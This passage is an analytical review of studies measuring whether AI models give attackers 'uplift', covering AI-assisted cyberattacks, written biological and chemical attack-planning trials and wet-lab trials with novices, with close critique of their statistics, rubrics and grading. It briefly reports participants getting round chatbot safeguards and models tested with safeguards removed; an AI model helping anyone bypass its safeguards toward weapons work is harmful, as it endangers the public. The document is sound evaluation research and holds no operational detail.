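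Official descriptions of the attacks mostly fit this account of greater scale. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC as saying that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. But the agency also credited the tools with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster and more exhaustively than people and cost little to run. It added that the attacks are noisy and so easy to detect, and that basic security measures would prevent nearly all of them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency likewise concluded that the tools increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the attackers' methods.

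Italy's cybersecurity agency went further, saying that the programs let less experienced attackers achieve a power and reach that traditional hacking rarely allowed, as Otto reported in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026). This need not contradict the NCSC, whose "typical" attacker already knows how to hack. The statement is the most direct official support for RAND's conclusion, but the agency was judging what the programs make possible and didn't count how many of the attackers would have failed without them.

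AI-assisted attacks are hard to count. The security company Sophos (2026) warns that AI help often leaves no trace in the data investigators collect, so the true number is probably higher than any company can document. But organisations that have just heard warnings about AI may look harder for it and report more. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that early in November British experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. This and the later report of a marked rise could both be true if attackers were using AI for some attacks they would have made anyway.

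AI developers can see what people ask their models to do, but investigators usually cannot. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and a request for malware does not show whether the person could have written it without AI.

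Anthropic found that the most dangerous attackers differed from others in the techniques they asked about, but it expects this difference to shrink as more people use AI for such techniques. The most dangerous attackers may then stand out by the software they build around a model so that it can carry out several stages of an attack unaided. Building such software takes much more skill than using someone else's.

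Using these programs still takes some skill. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that they are free but that criminals are still working out how to run them. On Russian-language forums, people are asking for tutors and offering to work for nothing to learn. Their task is harder than that of RAND's researchers, who used a commercial product in the ordinary way, because many of them are also looking for models without safeguards. Gray is watching for paid services that would run the whole system for customers, which would let people carry out attacks they cannot yet manage alone.

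## Biological and chemical tasks done on paper

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so most studies of AI and biology test only written work. Participants answer questions, write code or draft a plan without handling any materials. Researchers can mark questions with known answers against a key, which is almost as quick and clear as checking the hidden string in a hacking challenge, but experts have to judge whether an open-ended plan would work.

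AI gave novices large gains on questions with known answers, but the evidence from graded plans is more mixed and much harder to interpret.

### Questions with known answers

Zhang and colleagues in effect ran two experiments. In one, ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked on short biology questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. In the other, 47 people with a background in science or engineering worked on long coding and design tasks. They were randomly assigned to have AI or not, and most did only one task. Those with AI could use several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most of the short questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

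Alternating is a sensible design for a small group because each person is compared with themselves and practice improves results in both conditions about equally. In Meta's hacking test, the hour with AI always came second, so practice could have improved the results with AI more than those without it.

But the result depends heavily on the study's ten non-scientists. The allocation of tasks implies that they produced about 390 answers, while the other 47 participants made about 60 attempts. Those 390 answers show fairly precisely how these ten people used AI, but another ten might have used it better or worse.

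### What the figure of 4.16 measures

According to the study's abstract, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it. The 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, which is labeled an odds-ratio interval in the main text. Accuracy there is about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. These numbers are consistent only if 4.16 is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracies.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. If AI had multiplied accuracy itself by 4.16, the result would have been about 21%.

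Novices with AI were therefore about 3.5 times as accurate, a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points. Converting the ends of the interval in the same way gives a range of roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times. The effect is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but 3.5 is the number to compare with risk ratios from other trials.

The gap between the two kinds of ratio grows as success becomes more common. This table gives the scores for four of the tasks, with differences and ratios calculated from them:

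| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 23 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Practical questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31 points | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61 points | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −5 points | 0.9 | 0.8 |

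AI raised scores by a larger ratio on the virology questions and by more points on the pathogen questions. The very large gain on the coding task is uncertain because only about 15 people attempted it.

The scoring rule also affects the ratios. In the virology and pathogen questions, participants had to pick out every true statement from a list of between four and ten, and they got no credit if they made a single mistake. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right 6% of the time and a ten-statement question 0.1% of the time. Novices without AI scored 5% on the virology questions, so they may have done little better than guessing. Dividing by such a low score makes the ratio large. If they had scored 10%, the same score with AI would have given a ratio of 2.8 instead of 5.4.

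The AI group also came closer to the key when Zhang and colleagues counted how many selections each participant would have had to change to match it, so the gain is not just a product of this strict rule.

### The task where AI did not help

On the long virology design task, people with AI scored slightly lower than people without it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on. They suspect this left less for AI to do, because participants had to read the right source but didn't have to find it.

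If they are right, much of AI's value to a novice may come from finding and selecting information, and a novice who already has the right document may gain little. But only about 15 people did this task, so the small difference could easily be due to chance. The instructions to participants also left out a requirement that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in one part. The researchers dropped those criteria when marking the human answers but kept them for the models' answers.

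### Experts, and models working alone

Biology experts answered some of the same questions without AI. Novices with AI beat them on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. The novices scored 41% against the experts' 31% on the pathogen questions, and 28% against 22% on virology. The experts did better on questions about basic laboratory techniques in molecular biology, scoring 33% against the novices' 25%.

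The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90. It still shows that a beginner with AI and enough time can match a specialist's quick answer on some difficult questions.

Models working alone sometimes scored much higher than novices with AI. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 61% and 42%. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the gap probably came from people overruling correct answers.

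A novice could not count on getting the best model's score by copying its answers, because the researchers identified the best model only after marking, and a novice would not know which one to copy. The average model is a fairer comparison. On the pathogen questions, the average model scored 41.1% and novices with AI scored 41.3%, so the novices did about as well as they could expect to do by copying a model picked at random.

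Novices with AI did beat the models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model. The researchers suggest that people contribute more when questions are open-ended. But there were only 18 questions, so 28% would be about five correct answers. The researchers also stopped collecting answers to these questions early because some participants had found them posted in full online.

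### Confident wrong answers

Participants reported how confident they were in their answers. When they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. AI made participants' confidence more reliable, but they were still overconfident.

In hacking, a wrong command soon fails, but nothing in a written biology task shows a confident novice their mistakes. Most participants with AI did try to verify what the models told them. An overall accuracy of 17% is also more useful in hacking. Someone who could retry a hacking challenge with a 17% chance of success each time would probably succeed within a few tries, while someone with a list of biology answers that are 17% correct has no quick way to find the correct ones.

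Other weaknesses of the study are less serious. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The researchers could record AI use only on their own platform, so they had to trust the control group not to use it elsewhere. Any such use would have made the measured gain too small. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

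### RAND's test of attack plans

Two studies published in early 2024 tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND report, describes an exercise in which small teams played attackers. Three teams worked on each of four fictional scenarios. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

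These 12 teams were not novices. The researchers recommended that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone experienced with language models. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

Plans made with AI scored 3.30 on average and plans made without it scored 3.52. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for an attacker to carry out effectively. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of the time could not help with planning such an attack.

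The figures support a weaker conclusion. A rough calculation from the published results gives a 95% interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study, with only 12 plans, could have missed a gain of more than half a point. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The study therefore gives little information about how much the same model could have helped without safeguards.

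Results from three extra teams suggest that the people mattered more than the chatbots. Two teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, which makes them the closest to novices. Their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15. The third team, skilled at getting round chatbot safeguards, scored highest, with 5.24. But the researchers found that this result came mainly from careful reading of scientific papers, and the team's plan was also scored through a more lenient process. All three teams had AI, so their scores can't show how much it helped or hindered them.

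### OpenAI's study of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams and gave them five separate written tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Sessions lasted up to five hours.

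Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

The experts may have gained more than the students because of the model they used rather than their expertise. They had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests, while the students used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get round its safeguards. The experts' larger gain therefore may not contradict the pattern in hacking, where weaker participants appeared to gain more. OpenAI also found that its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

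None of the differences was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI made 50 comparisons (five measures on five tasks in two groups) and so required much stronger evidence for each one. At the usual threshold, two or three would have looked significant by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison.

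OpenAI questioned whether this caution suits a test meant to warn of danger. Scientists usually want to avoid reporting an effect that isn't real, but in such a test, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. That is a reasonable argument for choosing one main measure in advance and recruiting more people, though it doesn't make an inconclusive result positive.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, suggested that both organisations might have overstated their results. RAND announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack, but it had tested only whether they helped people write a plan. The same objection applies to any study that finds a large gain on paper.

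### Meta's test with chemical scenarios

Meta tested Llama 3 in a similar way later in 2024 and included chemical as well as biological scenarios. Pairs of people had six hours to write a fictional attack plan. Some pairs had no formal training and others had moderate skill. Each pair had either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and draw on a prepared collection of scientific papers.

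Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans, then discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or in the chemical and biological scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

This is one of very few human trials to cover chemistry, but its results are hard to assess because Meta's paper does not give the number of pairs, the scores or a confidence interval. Meta calculated in advance that it had enough participants, but the paper does not say what size of effect the trial was designed to detect, so readers cannot tell how large a benefit it might have missed.

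### Anthropic's trials with novices

In *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, credited Anthropic with one trial in July 2025 and six other developers with none. The six included OpenAI and Meta, although both had published trials of earlier models.

Anthropic described its trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report published with the models in May 2025. Novices had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had one of the Claude models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

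The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. It concluded that Sonnet 4 was below its level of concern but could not rule out a serious risk from Opus 4, and it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, so the results may exaggerate the gap between the two models.

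Opus 4 very probably improved the written plans, because 38 percentage points is a large gap even for groups this small. The ratio of the two groups' scores is much less certain. Anthropic gives the control score as 25% ± 13%. If the 13 is a margin of error, the true control average could be from 12% to 38%. Dividing the Opus 4 group's 63% by those figures gives ratios from 5.3 down to 1.7, before allowing for any uncertainty in the 63%. That range covers all the limits Anthropic had set for interpreting the result.

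Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the trial as an important update to RAND's finding and attributes the change to better models. That is probably part of the explanation, since models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025. But Anthropic also removed the safeguards that had frustrated some of RAND's teams, used novices instead of mixed teams, allowed days instead of weeks, and graded with a different kind of scale. To isolate the effect of better models, someone would have to give a 2023 model and a 2025 model to similar people under the same rules.

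Anthropic calls written trials much weaker evidence than real situations, where success also depends on practical skill, access to materials and persistence. Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to defeat the plan, but the plans of those with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, assessed this kind of evidence from outside the labs in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified because the existing tests were too limited to rule the danger out.

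### Trials with PhD biologists

For later models, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, lists two uplift trials, one on writing a virology protocol and the other on a catastrophic biological scenario. An online summary of the card's evaluations, *Section 2*, gives the average number of critical failures with each model:

| Model | Participants | Written task | Result |
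|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Novices | Acquisition plan | 42%, against 25% without AI |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Novices | Acquisition plan | 63%, against 25% without AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | PhD biologists | Virology protocol | 5.6 critical failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | PhD biologists | Virology protocol | 6.6 critical failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | PhD biologists | Virology protocol | 4.3 critical failures |

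People using Mythos Preview had the fewest critical failures, but nobody produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, graders judged no plan both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

People using Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people using the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful for this task, but variation among participants or graders is at least as likely to explain a difference this small. If so, the improvement from 5.6 to 4.3 is not firm evidence of progress either.

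The novice trial measured how well someone with little training could do with AI, while the later trials measured whether AI could improve the work of people who already understood the subject and could judge much of what a model told them. A good result for a PhD biologist therefore does not show that a beginner would do as well with the same model.

By June 2026, Anthropic's conclusions had become more worrying. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It thought the model still fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. This was an overall judgement from many kinds of evidence, so it can't be read as an uplift trial result.

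The September card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology. A trial without these safeguards therefore measures how much the underlying model can help people, which may be much more than Fable would help an ordinary customer.

### How a rubric shapes the result

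A rubric can accurately score a plan either by giving credit for each correct part or by requiring the parts to work together. Suppose a plan needs ten steps, and a novice gets four right without AI and eight with it. AI doubles the score if each step earns one mark, but the uplift is zero if only a complete plan counts, because both attempts fail.

The studies took different positions between these extremes. OpenAI gave no marks for advanced steps in a section if the participant had missed an earlier step that they depended on. RAND multiplied the biology and operations scores and took the square root, so that strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other. One team that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations received a combined score of 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

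Changing the rubric can also change the result of a finished trial. When Deloitte updated its rubric for the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic applied the new version to the plans from an earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and reported an uplift of 1.53 times. Anthropic was right to do this, because scores from different rubrics are not comparable. Results from different developers are hard to compare for the same reason, since each developer has its own tasks and marking scheme. Opus 4 probably helped people more than GPT-4 did, but a gain of 0.88 points on OpenAI's scale and an uplift of 2.53 times on Anthropic's do not establish this.

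Detailed rubrics for biological and chemical tasks usually have to stay secret, because a list of what a working plan contains would be dangerous. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the marks went to the steps that matter most.

### How far graders can be trusted

Graders differ even with a good rubric. RAND's experts scored each plan separately, then discussed it and scored it again. This process lowered scores by more than half a point on average, while the estimated effect of AI was less than a quarter of a point. It didn't bias the comparison between the 12 main teams, because all their plans went through it. But the plan from the highest-scoring team had not, and only four experts had scored it.

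Discussion lets experts point out errors others missed. It can also make them agree more than they otherwise would, if some defer to a confident colleague. The best check is to have two experts mark every plan independently and publish how often they agree before any discussion. OpenAI had one expert mark the answers, a second confirm the marks and an AI model check them again. If the second expert could see the first one's marks, their agreement is weak evidence that the marks were right.

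Graders should also not know who had AI. OpenAI concealed this from its graders, but they may have been able to tell from the writing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI wrote answers about 38 words longer and more often used step-by-step lists. A grader who notices this style could score the answer higher for its fluency or lower out of suspicion. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem with its completeness score, which is that people using a search engine don't always write down every detail they find, while a chatbot supplies plenty of detail unprompted. Some of the gain may therefore reflect how much people wrote rather than how much they knew.

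The Opus 4 card gives a small example of how unreliable expert grading can be. Anthropic had experts grade the models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 questions, while two older and generally weaker models each beat them on 18. Anthropic said the scores had low reliability because people graded the answers.

Software would mark answers more consistently, but it could also repeat the same mistakes. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues at RAND tested an automated grader on common laboratory procedures. They concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study, and they found it difficult to write rubrics that dealt properly with the order and clarity of steps.

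### What a critical error means

A count of critical errors is a better measure of a plan's usefulness than a percentage score, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still be useless. But how much an error matters depends on whether the person would find and fix it.

In an invented example, one plan has six critical errors and another has four. If the person has an even chance of correcting each error, independently of the others, the first plan has a 1.6% chance of ending up free of them and the second has a 6.3% chance, which is four times as high. If the person has a 90% chance of correcting each error, the chances are 53% and 66%, so having two fewer errors matters much less in relative terms. If the person can never recognise an error, both plans fail.

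A written trial may make a plan look worse than it is, because the trial ends before a persistent person could fix some of the errors. It may also make the plan look better than it is, because graders may miss practical problems that would appear only in the laboratory. The studies do not show which effect is larger.

Anthropic ran into the same problem when it tested models without human participants on questions about engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when testers counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic treated the average as more realistic because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the best of 30 would be the natural score, since the software immediately identifies the successful attempt.

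## Trials in working laboratories

A grader can only estimate whether a written plan would work. Laboratory results depend much less on opinion, because the cells live or die and an instrument measures what a participant has made. Very few groups have tested novices this way. Hong and colleagues ran the only large public trial, at Active Site, a research non-profit. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a pilot with ten people, and the UK's AI Security Institute has briefly described studies of its own.

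The evidence suggests that 2025 models helped novices start laboratory tasks and get further with them, but it does not show that AI helped novices finish a long sequence of difficult tasks.

### How the Active Site trial worked

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and were new to laboratory work, though about half were studying a biological subject. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five harmless tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), a DNA task that started with design work on a computer, and a production task that used living cells. The fifth was a measurement task.

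Participants received a goal for each task and almost nothing else. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked, but they could not ask anyone for help or study at home. The researchers blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. Both groups followed these rules, so the comparison is fair. But the AI may have helped participants more than it would help someone with a knowledgeable friend to ask.

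The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Before the random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using AI.

The researchers took unusual care to keep the people judging the results from knowing who had AI, a practice called blinding. Participants submitted samples under a code. Two couriers, who had no part in the design or analysis, collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together before staff tested it. The team publicly registered its main outcome before the trial began, so it could not later pick whichever result looked best.

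The researchers changed some rules, including the success threshold for the production task, which they lowered after the trial ended because they could supply only small amounts of one material. They lowered it before learning which participants had AI, so they could not have known which group would benefit. The same precautions limit any influence from the funders, who included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers.

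### Results for each task

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Warm-up | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4 points | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 14 points | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA task | 18.4% | 15.6% | −3 points | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
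| Production task | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6 points | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measurement task | 6.6% | 10.4% | 4 points | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The clearest sign of a benefit is in cell culture, where the P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for whether AI improved performance. A two-sided test, which also checks for whether AI worsened it, would give a P value nearly twice as high.

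Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Results for such a subgroup can mislead because AI might affect who keeps coming, but there is little sign of that here. Each group had 64 regular attenders, and only two of the less regular attenders in each group had succeeded. Leaving out the irregular attenders mainly removed people who had failed because they were absent, and the risk ratio barely changed, from 1.25 for all participants to 1.28. But a two-sided test would put even this result right at the threshold for significance, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

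The AI group was also faster at cell culture. Half of it had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control group. On average, AI saved about six days (95% interval 1 to 11). This average includes people who never succeeded, so it avoids the problem with the finishers' times in RAND's cyber trial. AI probably did help with cell culture, but the success rates and times come from the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

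### Why the main outcome and the pooled estimate differ

Low success rates left the trial with little power to detect a modest effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate suggests that AI helped, but the main outcome, measured in the same participants, gave a ratio of 0.79, which suggests that it got in the way.

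The main outcome depends on the nine people who finished all three core tasks. If two more people had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.48. This outcome also excludes partial success, so someone who completed two core tasks is scored the same as someone who left in the first week.

The direction of the main result comes mostly from the DNA task, the only one of the five in which the AI group did worse. Twelve people completed that task with AI and 14 without. About a third of those people in each group (4 with AI and 5 without) also completed the other two core tasks.

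The pooled estimate comes from a statistical model that allows for differences in people's skill and in task difficulty. The model treats AI's effects on the five tasks as related but not identical, so it moves unusual results towards the average when they come from tasks with few successes. The 1.42 is a prediction for a task that was not in the trial. For completing the core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helped.

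The two results are compatible, since the pooled estimate's interval lies entirely within the much wider interval for the main outcome. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but the researchers devised it after seeing how few people had succeeded. It also depends on AI having similar effects across tasks, which is hard to check with only five tasks.

The tasks were also not fully separate, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try the production task. Of those who did, 14 of 53 (26%) completed the production task with AI and 9 of 42 (21%) completed it without AI. About half of AI's apparent advantage in production came from getting more people through cell culture, so the pooled estimate may partly count one benefit twice. A modest benefit is still the most likely explanation for the results as a whole.

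### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. Active Site's summary for general readers gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps, probably because it counts only the core tasks.

Anyone who reaches a later step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through to the rest. Chance is therefore more likely to produce such a result here than across 22 independent steps, where it would almost never do so. Suppose 40 people in one group and 35 in another start a task, and a fifth of those remaining drop out at each step. The first group will lead at every step only because more people started in it.

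A second statistical model avoids this problem by comparing how far each person got in each task. It puts the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is reasonable evidence of a benefit, though weaker than "21 of 22" suggests.

Some steps show only that a person had begun a task or asked for materials. In the DNA task, the AI group made its first requests sooner than the control group but asked for the right materials at about the same rate. This resembles the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's cyber trial.

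Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. The DNA task gives little support for this within eight weeks. It required two products. More people made at least one with AI (22) than without (18), but fewer made both (12 with AI, 14 without). Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and a longer trial might have given the AI group time to make the second product.

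### How participants used the AI

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day to the models and searched the internet less than the control group did. Yet when the researchers asked at the end what had helped, both groups named YouTube most often, ahead of any single AI model.

A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, both of which are hard to explain in text. Because the control group had YouTube too, the trial measured what AI added to a resource that already taught many of these skills. AI might make more of a difference to someone without good videos.

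The AI group's belief that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. But the control group could only imagine how AI would have helped, while the AI group was judging a tool it had used. The AI group may also have started with unrealistic hopes, since it did at least slightly better than the control group on four of the five tasks.

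The 40% figure for people in the AI group who never uploaded an image may be too high, because the researchers could not export files from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all AI use. They would have counted anyone who uploaded images only to Claude as never having uploaded one.

People who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful. Hong and colleagues tested this only for cell culture, where people whose average use per session was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of success. The 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial could have missed a strong relationship. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because people may ask more questions when they are doing badly.

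Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Prior biology experience made no detectable difference, though nobody in the trial had much. The researchers also found no sign that AI helped some kinds of participant more than others. They could not test whether beginners gain more than experts, as the cyber studies suggest, because the trial included only novices.

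### Hands-on skill and wrong advice

Some people attributed the trial's result to tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If that is what novices lack, a model that writes better text may not help them much.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months. They accept that novices face a real barrier in diagnosing undocumented failures, which takes years of experience.

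Part of their evidence is that many people learn basic laboratory skills every year, including more than 130,000 who received biology degrees in the United States in 2022. Most of those people had teachers, so this is weak evidence about someone working alone. The Active Site trial is a better test because nobody taught the participants any technique. Without AI, 78% completed the warm-up and 55% succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be much harder, because people usually learn it from a mentor. The result supports the view that novices can learn some basic skills in weeks, at least in a fully equipped laboratory.

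Rodriguez and colleagues looked for other reasons why people failed the DNA task. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, which made it seem that nearly all the failures happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, only some of them right. Participants' notebooks show what they actually used in their last attempt:

| What happened in the DNA task | People in the AI group |
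|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a design that could not have worked | 31 |
| Had a workable design but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Unworkable designs stopped nearly twice as many people as later failures did. Choosing a design is computer work, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Of the 29 people with a workable design, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable design, the same success rate would have produced about 25 successes instead of 12.

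That is probably too optimistic. The people who found a workable design may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%. Their count covers only the AI group, so it does not show whether people without AI chose unworkable designs less often. Still, the count shows that lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle, and that better models could remove some of the others.

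Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than the 2026 models did. This matters for novices, who often don't know which details to include. A model that can infer what a confused beginner needs may help more than one that only has more biological knowledge.

Both analyses come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and share an author, so they are not independent opinions. The count from the notebooks is still much stronger evidence than a general argument about how quickly people learn.

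### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory biology. In a task that took about three days, participants had to make a common laboratory bacterium produce a particular peptide (a small protein), which staff then tried to detect by mass spectrometry. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each participant could make two attempts.

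| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Staff detected the peptide | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The paper's text mentions only one control participant who finished on the second attempt, but its table shows two, which matches its total of three. The AI group did better in all three comparisons, but by only one or two people. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least this much on the first attempt about a quarter of the time.

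Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which in the AI group could include help with writing a better question for the model. The researchers wanted everyone to complete as much of the task as possible so that they could observe where problems arose. That was sensible for a pilot, but it makes the groups harder to compare, and the success rates do not measure what a novice could do alone, with or without AI.

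The observations were more informative than the scores. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. People found the voice and video distracting and mostly relied on text. The o1 model seemed to avoid these errors, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

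Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance. They argue that people differ greatly in aptitude and motivation, and that a laboratory study will usually be too small to test a hypothesis properly. They prefer to record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and watch how people use the AI. Developers could then see where AI helps and where a safeguard might work, such as refusing to give instructions for particular equipment.

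The later analysis of the Active Site trial supports part of this argument. Participants' notebooks and conversations revealed a problem with the models' advice that could not be seen in the success rates. But description alone cannot show whether AI left people better off. Only the comparison with the control group shows that people with AI probably did better at cell culture despite plenty of wrong advice. Someone who watched only the AI group might reasonably have concluded that AI was a hindrance.

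The Los Alamos researchers also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because this leaves more room to measure uplift. But if few people can complete them with AI either, the result is a floor effect, as in the Active Site trial. The researchers also suggest dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This reduces the problem because every segment then has enough participants for a useful comparison.

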